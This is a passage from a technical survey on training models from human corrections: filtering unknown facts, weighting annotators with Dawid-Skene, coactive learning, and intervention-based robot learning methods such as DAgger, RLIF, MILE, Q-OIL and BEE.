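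That remedy wouldn't stop a model from inventing the state of a patient's knee, because the penalty protects facts the model already has, and it never had any about this patient's knee. Kaplan and colleagues count only questions the model could answer before fine-tuning, so they measure forgetting. They don't measure whether the model has also become more willing to guess when it doesn't know, which is closer to the problem with clinical notes.

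In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on guessing. They broke human-written answers to chatbot prompts into single claims, then asked Qwen 3 4B, before any fine-tuning, five questions about each factual claim. Another language model rewrote the answers without the claims that Qwen couldn't reliably recall. The researchers then trained Qwen on either the original or the rewritten answers and had it write biographies of 500 people.

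A fact-checking system found support for 36% of the claims in Qwen's biographies with the original answers and 56% with the rewritten ones. However, with the rewritten answers, Qwen declined to write 252 of the biographies, up from 4, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half. Becker and colleagues therefore describe the trained model as more cautious and don't claim that it conveys more facts.

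In a separate experiment, Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims in the training answers, keeping the number of refusals in each set the same. Training only on known claims led to 214 refusals and 52% support. An equal mix of known and unknown claims led to 13 refusals and 40% support, and only unknown claims led to 4 refusals and 39% support. For this problem, removing half the unknown claims brought almost no benefit, unlike in Jeong and colleagues' experiment. They tested only one model and dataset, so the difference may not hold generally.

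Instead of removing an unknown fact from the training set, one can change its answer to "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues did this with a training set where half the facts were unknown. With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without the change, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. The change therefore reduced right answers from 43% to 36% of all questions, but it also reduced wrong answers from 57% to 22%.

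In a clinical note, the equivalent would be to replace the doctor's finding with a reminder to record the state of the knee. The model would then learn that a finding belongs there and that it has to come from the doctor. Jeong and colleagues test only reverting the edit, which discards this information.

### Weighing annotators by how often they agree

Evidence can't settle every correction. The conversation may be ambiguous, or the correction may depend on whether most doctors would make it, which no document can show. In such cases, Jeong and colleagues took majority votes among nurse practitioners, which gives careful and careless voters equal weight.

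In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for giving better annotators more weight without an answer key. It requires questions with a fixed set of answers, such as "Should this edit stay?", because two people who rewrite a paragraph will almost never produce the same text.

The method has two sets of unknowns, the true answers and the annotators' error rates. Either would be easy to estimate if one knew the other, so the method alternates between them. It starts with a guess at the true answers, for example by majority vote. It treats this guess as correct and counts how often each annotator $k$ gives answer $l$ when the true answer is $j$, which yields an estimate $\pi^{(k)}_{jl}$. With these estimates, it recalculates how probable each answer is for question $i$:

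$$P(T_i = j \mid \text{answers}) \propto p_j \prod_k \pi^{(k)}_{j,\,a_{ik}}.$$

Here $T_i$ is the true answer, $p_j$ is how common answer $j$ is overall, and $a_{ik}$ is annotator $k$'s answer. The method then uses the new probabilities to re-estimate the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose two answers are equally common, and three annotators are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The strong annotator says that an edit should stay, and both weak ones say that it should go. The probability that the strong annotator is right and both weak ones are wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The edit should therefore stay with probability 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, although a majority vote would remove it.

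It may seem surprising that anyone can find these accuracies without knowing a single right answer. The information is in how often pairs of annotators agree. If two annotators have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and make their errors independently, then

$$2 \times (\text{agreement rate}) - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1).$$

The weak annotators agree with each other 52% of the time, and each agrees with the strong one 58% of the time. The left-hand side is therefore 0.04 for the weak pair and 0.16 for each of the other pairs. For the strong annotator, this gives $(2a - 1)^2 = 0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64$, so $a$ is 0.9, assuming the annotator does better than chance. Dawid and Skene's procedure should arrive at the same values with enough questions, but it might not with only 100, because an agreement rate of 52% could easily come out as 47% or 57% by chance.

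### When annotators share an error

The calculation works only if the annotators' errors are independent. Suppose the two weak annotators see the same draft and both accept its answers on some of the questions. The draft is right 60% of the time, so their accuracy doesn't change. But they now agree with each other more often, which raises the method's estimate of their accuracy.

| Questions on which both accept the draft | Estimated accuracy, strong annotator | Estimated accuracy, weak annotators | Estimated chance that the strong one is right when outvoted | True chance |
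|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| One in eight | 70% | 70% | 30% | 81% |
| Half | 61% | 86% | 4% | 84% |
| All | 58% | 100% | 0% | 86% |

If the weak annotators accept the draft on just one question in eight, the method estimates that all three annotators are equally good and picks the majority answer. If they always accept it, the method estimates that they are never wrong and that the strong annotator is barely better than chance. More questions would only make these wrong estimates more precise. A majority vote is no better in this situation, but it doesn't assign its answers a probability of 100%.

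Adding annotators doesn't remove errors that they share. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a fluent draft misleads nearly all of them on 5% of the questions, the majority can't be right more than 95% of the time, however many people vote. Shared errors are likely in correction work because annotators read the same draft and tend to be anchored by it. Agreement between AI models has the same weakness if the models make the same mistakes.

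Guo (2021), in *Learning From How Humans Correct*, used a model as the second annotator. People labelled 2.04 million texts, and a model was trained on most of those labels. People then relabelled the 300,000 texts on which the model's prediction differed from the original label. A new model trained on the revised labels scored 91.7% on the test texts, up from 83.3%. But the people relabelling saw both the old label and the model's prediction, and they relabelled 5,880 test texts in the same way, so part of the gain could come from test labels moving towards the model's predictions. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because a separate human evaluation of 5,000 texts also found an improvement, from 88.0% to 97.2%.

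Like the audits of answer keys, this procedure misses errors that the person and the model share. These may be common, because a model trained on people's labels also learns their consistent mistakes. If annotators usually mislabel a certain kind of text, the procedure may even flag the few correct labels. Having some annotators answer before they see the draft or the model's label would expose more of these shared errors, but they would have to work from scratch, which correcting drafts was supposed to avoid.

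## Learning from corrections that improve but do not perfect

Comparing annotators with one another requires several people and questions with fixed answers, and a user who fixes a draft in passing provides neither. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) proposed *coactive learning*, a way to learn from such a user that requires only that the corrected output be better than the draft.

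Their main example is a search engine that lists pages A, B, C and D, in that order. A user who clicks on B and D would probably have preferred the order B, D, A, C. That order may be far from the best list, since the ideal page may not be among the four, but the system can still learn from the improvement.

### Measuring an improvement

In round $t$, the system receives a context $x_t$ and presents a draft $y_t$, and the person returns a corrected output $y'_t$. The *utility* $U(x,y)$ is a number for how good output $y$ is for that person. The system never observes it, and the person doesn't have to be able to state it. The *gap* is the difference in utility between the best possible output $y^*_t$ and the draft, and the *regret* is the average gap over $T$ rounds:

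$$\text{REG}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[U(x_t, y^*_t) - U(x_t, y_t)\big].$$

A correction is *α-informative* if it closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap, apart from a shortfall $\xi_t$, called the *slack*:

$$U(x_t, y'_t) - U(x_t, y_t) \ge \alpha\,\big[U(x_t, y^*_t) - U(x_t, y_t)\big] - \xi_t.$$

Suppose the draft has a utility of 0.5 and the best output 0.9, so the gap is 0.4. A correction that raises the utility to 0.7 closes half the gap and satisfies the condition for $\alpha = 0.5$ with no slack. One that raises it to 0.6 needs a slack of 0.1 at $\alpha = 0.5$, but none at $\alpha = 0.25$. One that lowers it to 0.4 needs a slack of 0.3 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Choosing a smaller $\alpha$ can remove the need for slack when a correction improves the draft only slightly, but not when it makes the draft worse.

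### The preference perceptron

Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features, $U(x,y) = w_* \cdot \phi(x,y)$. Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers describing the output, and $w_*$ is a list of weights for how much the person cares about each. The system knows the features and has to learn the weights. Their algorithm, the *preference perceptron*, has four steps:

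1. Start with all weights at zero, $w_1 = 0$.
2. In each round, present the draft $y_t$ with the highest score $w_t \cdot \phi(x_t, y)$.
3. Receive the corrected output $y'_t$.
4. Add the features of the corrected output to the weights and subtract those of the draft: $w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t, y'_t) - \phi(x_t, y_t)$.

Suppose a user wants emails to have bullet points and a closing summary. Each of these two features is 1 if an email has it and 0 if not. Both weights start at zero, so every email scores zero, and the system happens to write one with neither feature. The user is busy and adds only the bullet points, so the weights become (1, 0). The next email has bullet points but happens to have no summary, and this time the user adds one. Both versions have bullet points, so the weight for that feature stays the same, and the weights become (1, 1). From then on the system writes emails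 with both. In the first round, imitating the corrected email would have reinforced leaving out the summary.

The preference perceptron's update is similar to the ordinary perceptron's, but it doesn't require the right answer each time. It also doesn't require the value of $\alpha$, which appears only in the analysis.

### Why the regret shrinks

The proof compares how fast two quantities grow. Let $d_t$ be the change to the weights in round $t$, and let $R$ be the maximum length of a feature vector.

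The weights themselves grow slowly. After an update, their squared length is

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = \|w_t\|^2 + 2\,w_t \cdot d_t + \|d_t\|^2.$$

The system presented the draft with the highest score, so the corrected output can't score higher under the same weights. The middle term is therefore never positive. The last term is at most $4R^2$, since two vectors of length $R$ can differ by at most $2R$. The squared length therefore grows by at most $4R^2$ per round, and after $T$ rounds the length is at most $2R\sqrt{T}$.

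Meanwhile, the overlap between the learned and the true weights grows with every improvement:

$$w_* \cdot w_{T+1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_* \cdot d_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[U(x_t, y'_t) - U(x_t, y_t)\big].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the overlap of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths. The improvements therefore add up to at most $2R\|w_*\|\sqrt{T}$. If people kept making improvements of the same size, the total would grow in proportion to $T$ and eventually exceed this limit. So the average improvement has to shrink, and since each correction closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap (apart from slack), the average gap shrinks too. Putting the definition of α-informative feedback into the inequality gives

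$$\text{REG}_T \le \frac{2R\,\|w_*\|}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t.$$

The table shows this bound when $R$ and the length of $w_*$ are both 1. Utilities then lie between −1 and 1, so the regret can't exceed 2.

| Corrections | Average slack | Bound for α = 0.5 | Bound for α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
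| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.104 | 0.52 |

Small improvements only slow learning down. A corrector who closes a tenth of the gap each time needs 25 times as many rounds to reach the same bound as one who closes half. Slack is more serious because more data doesn't reduce its effect. An average slack of 0.05 adds 0.1 to the bound for the corrector who closes half the gap and 0.5 for the one who closes a tenth, however many rounds there are.

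Learning from small improvements may lead to less regret than the bound suggests. In *Coactive Learning for Interactive Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Cohen (2015) simulated corrections to French–English translations at $\alpha$ of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The regret at 0.1 was much less than ten times the regret at 1, as Shivaswamy and Joachims had found for search results. This is partly because the simulated users often improved a draft by more than the minimum.

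Perfect corrections wouldn't change the rate much. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that even if the person supplies the best output every time, no algorithm can guarantee that regret falls faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. In their worst case, every round depends on a feature that has never come up before, so earlier corrections don't help.

Updating less often also slows learning. If developers update the weights only once every 100 rounds, the part of the theoretical bound that doesn't depend on slack becomes ten times as large, although the slowdown in experiments was milder.

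### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Some wrong corrections leave no lasting error. Suppose a corrector closes half the gap 80% of the time and makes the draft worse by the same amount the other 20%. On average, each correction closes 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the gap. Shivaswamy and Joachims show that the bound then holds for the expected regret, with $\alpha = 0.3$ and no slack. In the example with 10,000 corrections, the bound is about 0.07. *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015), the journal version, also allows negative slack, so an unusually good correction can make up for a bad one.

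Such averaging doesn't help if the mistakes are consistent. For example, a doctor who wrongly believes that one drug is safer than another may always replace the safer one. A colleague who is right to make the same replacement leaves the same record. An algorithm that receives only corrections can't distinguish the two doctors, whatever its bound.

Whether good corrections can offset harmful ones also depends on the loss function. A hospital, for example, may consider one disastrous note worse than ten slightly flawed ones. For losses that grow faster than the gap, the bounds in the journal version include only the positive slack, so good corrections no longer offset harmful ones.

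### Searchers and robot trainers

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether ordinary user behaviour yields better rankings, using records of 16 undergraduates who had each answered ten questions with Google. For each question, they built a corrected list by moving every result the student had clicked to the top of the first list. Five other people then ranked the results by relevance. By their rankings, the corrected list was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases the two lists were identical, because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing.

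About a third of the students had unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order, and another third had received them with the top two swapped. Their clicks still improved the lists. Good pages are harder to find in a bad list, but a bad list is also easier to improve. But the study had about five students per condition, so it could have missed moderate differences. It also tested only whether the corrections were improvements and didn't estimate $\alpha$.

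*Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013) showed that earlier coactive learning algorithms can be unstable and ineffective when feedback is substantially biased or noisy. Clicks on search results are biased, for example, because people tend to click on whatever is near the top. The paper's remedy is to show users slightly altered rankings, which worked substantially better than earlier methods in a study on a live search engine.

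Coactive learning suits robots because demonstrating a good movement can be hard. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, taught two robots how people want them to carry things, for example keeping a knife away from people and an egg carton close to the table. The robot proposes a path for its arm. The person can pick a better path from a ranked list, or correct one bad point on the path by moving the arm by hand or on a screen. Moving one point away from a vase can leave the rest of the path as bad as before, but the preference perceptron allows for such partial corrections.

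Jain and colleagues compared their version of the perceptron with a method that treats every corrected path as the best one. The scores below are the expert rating of each method's top-ranked path, as a share of the highest rating available, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

| Method | Grocery checkout | Household chores |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path style planning, no preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
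| Hand-written rules | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Corrected paths treated as best | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Preference perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

In the checkout task, treating corrected paths as the best ones did worse than hand-written rules. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the contradictory examples the method accumulates. If a user fixes one fault today and another tomorrow, the first corrected path still contains the second fault, yet the method treats that path as the best one. The two learning methods also update their weights differently, so their different assumptions may not fully explain the gap in scores.

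In a user study, five undergraduates trained a robot on ten checkout tasks. Each task took them about 5.5 minutes, and on average they picked a better path three times and moved the arm twice. They rated the resulting paths 3.8 out of 5 on average. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the students had kept correcting each path until they were satisfied with it.

The condition also extends to feedback that isn't a corrected output. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, convert an instruction such as "avoid doors" into a penalty for each action the robot could take. They require that the action with the lowest penalty close at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap. In their experiments, programs gave the feedback to a simulated car.

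### Where the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that a weighted sum of the features can express what the person wants. When it can't, even a corrector who is always right produces slack. In one of Shivaswamy and Joachims' experiments, simulated users moved the search results with the best human ratings to the top. No weighted sum of the available features reproduces those ratings exactly, and the regret levelled off above zero.

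The translation experiment also shows that a weighted sum of features can be only a loose measure of quality. Sokolov and colleagues fitted a utility with 14 features to human-corrected translations and used it to choose the simulated corrections. At $\alpha = 0.1$, they found a correction that needed no slack for 5,725 of 6,881 sentences. By construction, the utility rated all of these corrections as improvements, but only 52% were closer to the human corrector's version than the draft was, and 24% were further from it.

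The same difficulty arises if the corrector knows something that the features leave out, such as the state of a patient's knee. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) tested this with route-planning problems in which only the simulated expert could see some of the features, so no set of weights could avoid corrections altogether.

Improvements are also unlikely to be proportional to the gap. Someone with time to fix one error will fix one whether the draft has one or ten. If the errors are equally bad, that closes the whole gap in the first case but only a tenth of it in the second, so $\alpha$ can be at most 0.1 to cover both cases without slack. For drafts with a hundred errors, it can be at most 0.01.

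Goetschalckx and colleagues replaced this assumption with one that suits a busy person better. Their expert makes one small change after another, each raising the utility by at least a fixed amount $\kappa$, and stops when no available change is worth the effort. They then bound the average number of changes per problem instead of the regret. For the preference perceptron, the bound is

$$\frac{2R\,\|w_*\|}{\kappa\sqrt{T}}.$$

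If $R$ and the length of $w_*$ are both 1 and $\kappa = 0.1$, the expert makes at most 0.2 changes per problem on average over 10,000 problems. A variant multiplies each update by the number of changes the expert made, so drafts that needed more changes count for more. Its bound is $4R^2\|w_*\|^2/(\kappa^2 T)$, which is 0.04 changes per problem for the same values. This limits the total to 400 changes, regardless of the number of problems. The variant did best in most of the tests, but worst in one of those without hidden features.

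However, an expert who has stopped making changes hasn't necessarily received the best output. In the route-planning tests, the expert could replace only two connections at a time. If a route can be shortened only by replacing three at once, the expert leaves it unchanged. The new bound therefore guarantees less work for the expert but doesn't guarantee a small gap.

### From weighted sums to language models

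Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to language models in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. Their algorithm, CoRLL, samples one or more answers from the current model and presents the one it scores highest. It adds that answer and the corrected version to its preference pairs, then updates the model with DPO. Unlike with a fixed collection of edits, people always correct the current model's output, which avoids the stale edits that Dhaipule and colleagues had to work around.

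Without a weighted sum, half of the guarantee is lost. The new bound is

$$\text{REG}_T \le \frac{L_T}{\alpha T} + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t,$$

where $L_T$ is the total loss of whatever method learns to rank the pairs. For weighted sums, $L_T$ is at most $2R\|w_*\|\sqrt{T}$, which gives the old bound again. For neural networks, Tucker and colleagues don't expect a comparable formula, so only experiments can show whether $L_T/T$ shrinks. The slack term is the same as before.

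The proof also assumes that the draft has the highest score of all possible outputs, but a language model has far too many possible outputs to check. CoRLL approximates this by picking the highest-scoring of a few samples. In a test with a small model, picking from three samples instead of one helped, but picking from nine added little.

Tucker and colleagues simulated the corrector with a second language model, trained in advance as an expert on the task. In one version, the expert wrote several answers and returned the one that was only slightly better than the draft. In another, it rewrote only the last few tokens of the draft. The models trained on these corrections improved in every case, even when the expert rewrote just the last five tokens of a summary.

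They also tested wrong corrections. If none of the expert's answers was better than the draft, the expert returned its best one anyway. These harmful corrections became more common as the drafts improved, as one would expect if the corrector stays the same while the model gets better. They reached more than 35% for summaries and more than 45% for a chatbot, but hardly affected learning. With or without them, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 67% of the time and its chatbot answers 59% of the time.

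This result offers limited reassurance, because the harmful corrections were the best of the expert's failed attempts and many were probably only slightly worse than the draft. Nothing made them repeat the same mistake either, so they resemble random errors that average out. The expert also couldn't be consistently wrong, because the expert's own scores defined what counted as better. Nobody has shown that CoRLL would work with a corrector who holds a firm false belief, and the slack term suggests that it wouldn't.

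For comparison, the researchers trained models on error-free choices between two of the model's own answers. These models had lower win rates, at 56% for summaries and 54% for the chatbot. But the corrected outputs came from a model already trained for the task, so they contained information that a choice between two drafts can't provide. People who correct drafts might offer a similar advantage if they know more than the model.

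Misra and colleagues instead assume a balance equation, which restricts how often people edit in each direction, whereas α-informative feedback restricts how much the edits improve the output. Someone who replaces one mediocre draft with an equally mediocre one can satisfy the balance equation, but coactive learning counts the remaining gap as slack. The two theories also differ in how they treat a false belief that users share. Misra and colleagues make it part of the target, because their best output is the one users would leave alone. Coactive learning counts it as slack if utility means true quality, but the model learns the falsehood in both cases.

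Evidence from real chatbot users is mixed. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied users' follow-up messages, such as requests for clarification, in two large collections of conversations. Using the content of these messages, and not only whether they were positive or negative, improved a model on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports a more favourable result. When a model revised corrupted answers to hard prompts, feedback increased the share of substantive improvements relative to changes of style. Human annotators also judged whether the revisions addressed the user's feedback. This is a good test of whether the model followed the user, but a revision that introduces the user's own mistake can also pass it.

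## Treating an intervention as evidence, not as the right action

Coactive learning tolerates some bad corrections but requires corrections to be improvements on average. When people correct a moving machine, their corrections may not meet even that requirement. Suppose a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a self-driving car hits an obstacle. This prevents a crash, but a car that learned to copy it would approach every obstacle at full speed and then brake hard. The fact that the driver felt the need to take over is more useful evidence than the braking itself. Such a takeover is an *intervention*, in which a person takes control of a running system and acts in its place.

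### Labelling the states the learner reaches

The simplest way to train a robot from a person's actions is to record an expert doing the task and imitate the recording. Suppose the resulting policy disagrees with the expert in 0.1% of the situations the expert encountered, and the task takes 100 steps. That averages 0.1 mistakes per attempt, but a single mistake can take the robot somewhere the expert never went, where it has no relevant training and may do everything wrong from then on. Each mistake can lead to up to 100 wrong steps, for an average of up to 10 per attempt. In general, an error rate of $\epsilon$ over $T$ steps can lead to up to $T^2\epsilon$ wrong steps on average, and on some problems the number does grow this fast.

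Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") to prevent this. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The expert does the task, and the developers train a policy on the recording.
2. The policy does the task, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action they would have taken there.
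3. The developers add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The robot now gets training data for the situations its own mistakes lead to. If $J(\pi)$ is the total cost of the learned policy and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the expert, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the rate of disagreement in states that the *learner* reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. We can prove this by starting with the expert doing the whole task and handing the steps to the learner one by one, from the first. Each handover adds at most $u$, and only if the two disagree at that step, which happens with an average probability of $\epsilon$. The $T$ handovers therefore add at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u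 = 1$, the example gives 0.1 instead of 10.

This helps only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. A good driver can steer a drifting car back into its lane within a few steps, so $u$ is small. But no driver can recover once the car has gone over a cliff, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

The proof doesn't require a good expert, but it only compares the learner with the expert, so DAgger guarantees a near-optimal policy only if the expert is near-optimal. DAgger also can't reduce $\epsilon$ below what the best available policy achieves. If the expert reacts to something the robot's sensors don't detect, the resulting disagreement remains no matter how many labels the expert provides.

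Naming the right steering angle at every moment while somebody else drives is also unnatural. *HG-DAgger* (2018) instead lets the expert watch, take over at will and hand back control, and trains on the expert's actions during those takeovers. In other variants, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the robot itself requests help, which works only as well as it can estimate when it needs help. All these methods treat the expert's actions as the right ones, so they would teach the car to brake at the last second.

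### Learning from the moment of the takeover

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) replaces imitation with reinforcement learning. The step just before a person takes over gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The person's actions also go into the training data, as examples of what happens after an action rather than as targets to copy.

In the experiments, the algorithm values an action by the rewards that follow it, multiplied by 0.99 for every step of delay. If the car is certain to cause a takeover, its last action before the takeover is worth −1, and driving too fast 20 steps earlier is worth about −0.82. Slowing down at that point is worth 0 if it avoids the takeover. The car therefore learns to slow down early, although the driver never demonstrated this. Because it is learning to avoid takeovers, it learns to drive well only if the driver takes over at the right times.

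Luo and colleagues state this assumption as a rule. If the person's own action would be better than the robot's by more than some margin, they intervene with a high probability, such as 95%. Otherwise they intervene only 5% of the time. The person may be much better at judging which action is better than at performing the task. For example, many people who can't park well can tell when a car is about to hit the kerb.

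The researchers tested RLIF with simulated experts of varying skill. The table shows two of their tasks, rotating a pen with a robotic hand and making a two-legged robot walk. The pen score is the percentage of successful attempts, and the walking score is a percentage of a strong expert's performance.

| Task | Expert's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF, takeovers by the rule | RLIF, random takeovers |
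|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 73 | 88 | 43 |
| Pen | 40 | 60 | 81 | 34 |
| Pen | 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Walking | 110 | 54 | 109 | 107 |
| Walking | 70 | 45 | 100 | 76 |
| Walking | 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |

With the weakest walking expert, RLIF scored 103 and HG-DAgger scored 12. When takeovers happened at random, RLIF scored only 19, so most of the useful information was in when the expert chose to take over. With the best walking expert, though, a version of HG-DAgger with frequent random takeovers beat RLIF, scoring 113.

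The weak experts had help from a far better judge, which decided when they should step in. When the researchers replaced this judge with one trained on data from an expert scoring only 10, the result with the weakest walking expert fell from 103 to 34. All the methods also started from a few demonstrations by a strong expert, and imitating those alone scored 44 on the walking task. RLIF therefore still needs competent people, but they can be competent at judging instead of acting.

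In a test with a human operator, a real robot learned to fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5 mm tolerance. Training took six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and the robot then succeeded in all 20 test attempts. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds.

### When people intervene and when they don't

RLIF penalises the step before a takeover but draws no distinction between a step that the person approved of and one that they merely tolerated. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that the absence of an intervention is evidence as well. They model the probability of a takeover in state $s$ as

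$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\Phi\big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a'}[Q(s,a')] - c\big)\Big].$$

Here $a$ is the action the person would take, $a'$ is the action they expect from the robot, $Q$ measures how good an action is, and $c$ is the effort of intervening. The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a robot arm is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. If taking over would improve the outcome by 2 and the effort is 1, the probability of a takeover is $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. If the jar is plastic, the improvement may be only 0.5, and the probability falls to 31%.

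MILE adjusts the policy until this formula predicts both when the person takes over and when they don't. It also imitates the person's actions during takeovers, so it still needs a reasonably good corrector. As we saw earlier, counting every unmarked word in a translation as approved is risky. MILE treats silence more cautiously, since a person may let a small mistake pass if stepping in is a nuisance. But the developers set $c$ by hand, and the method can't distinguish someone who is satisfied from someone who has stopped paying attention.

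In a test on a real robot arm, MILE learned to put a block through a matching hole with 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each. Methods that imitate the interventions barely improved in that time. MILE also did well in simulated tests, but these are weaker evidence because the simulated people intervened according to MILE's own formula. In a study with ten participants, the formula predicted real takeovers better than an ordinary neural network. But it considers only the current state, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

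Such waiting seems to be common. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks and recorded about 200,000 steps. To judge each action, they trained a strong reference policy that could estimate how far the robot was from success. By this measure, the robot's actions just before a takeover were hardly worse than its other actions. These moments stood out because the robot had made little progress over the preceding steps. This contradicts RLIF's rule, in which people react to a single bad action. The step that gets the −1 may come well after the mistake, so the algorithm needs more experience to trace the problem back.

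The paper describes the participants as intervening when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If they were also told to do this, the finding partly reflects their instructions. A rule based on stalled progress predicted takeovers better than one based on bad actions, catching 61% of them compared with 45%. It was still unreliable, since more than four out of five of its predictions were false alarms.

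The participants' corrections were often poor. A typical correcting action left the robot about three times as many steps from the goal as the best action would have, compared with about two times for ordinary human demonstrations. In 30% of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. So even the weaker assumption that a correction improves on the robot's action often fails for single actions. Scoring against the reference policy may underrate the corrections, since a person's attempt to grasp an object from the left can score badly if the policy grasps from the right. But a robot that imitates such corrections will still have trouble, because it learns two incompatible ways of doing the task.

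Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that corrections are useful as hints about where to explore. Their method, Q-OIL, uses an ordinary reward for completing the task and adds a bonus for each step under human control, which makes the robot more likely to try similar actions. With a naive version of this bonus, the robot would also learn to value getting stuck, because getting stuck brings human help and reinforcement learning passes rewards back to the steps that led to them.

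To prevent this, Q-OIL uses two *critics*, networks that estimate how much reward will follow an action. The task critic $Q_{\text{task}}$ learns only from the task reward. The optimistic critic, which guides the policy, learns the target

$$r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $b$ is the bonus (0 unless a person is in control), and $\gamma$ discounts the value of the next state and action. That value comes from the task critic, which has never received a bonus, so the bonus counts only for the step that earned it. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus matters less and less. In simulations, performance with the two critics stayed stable when the researchers varied the bonus 50-fold, but with a single critic it got worse as the bonus grew.

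Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL did best, while RLIF failed to learn within the allotted time. In a harder test, a two-armed robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts. It never succeeded when trained with a method that combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections.

### Following the correction only where people are consistent

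A correction can be precise in one respect and arbitrary in another. Someone guiding a robot's arm to plug a charger into a phone has to line the charger up with the socket, but may hold the arm's elbow at any of several angles. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that treats the precise and arbitrary parts of a correction differently.

BEE starts from a *vision-language-action model*, a general robot model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. This model stays fixed and proposes a short sequence of movements, its draft, which a smaller policy then adjusts. A separate correction model learns from past interventions how a person would change each proposal. For every dimension $d$ of the movement, it predicts the corrected value $\hat a_d$ and the spread $\sigma_d$ of people's corrections around it. The policy learns from a task reward while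 trying to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{(a_d - \hat a_d)^2}{\sigma_d^2} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $a_d$ is the value that the policy chooses, $D$ is the number of dimensions, and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed limit (0.3 in the phone-charging task). If the policy departs from the predicted correction by 0.1 in a dimension with a spread of 0.1, that dimension contributes 1 to the sum. With a spread of 0.3, the same departure contributes only 0.11. In the phone-charging task, the spread of the corrections did differ about threefold between the most consistent joint and the most variable one, so a departure in the former counted roughly nine times as much.

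The researchers compared BEE with RLT, an earlier method that replaces the model's proposal with the person's correction in the training data. They used three tasks on a real robot (plugging in a phone charger, hanging a bag of snacks on a rack and aligning a cloth with a frame) and one in simulation (placing a bowl on a plate). They tested each trained policy 60 times per task.

| Task | Success before training | Success with RLT | Success with BEE | Human control during training, RLT | Human control during training, BEE |
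|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charger | 90% | 58% | 100% | 23% | 12% |
| Bag of snacks | 0% | 22% | 85% | 62% | 17% |
| Cloth | 37% | 73% | 90% | 85% | 65% |
| Bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 90% | 26% | 27% |

On average, BEE succeeded in 91% of attempts and RLT in 58%. All the methods had the same small amount of robot time. RLT reached 97% on the phone charger when it had about three times as much training data. The figures for the phone charger and the cloth include only the final, delicate phase of the task.

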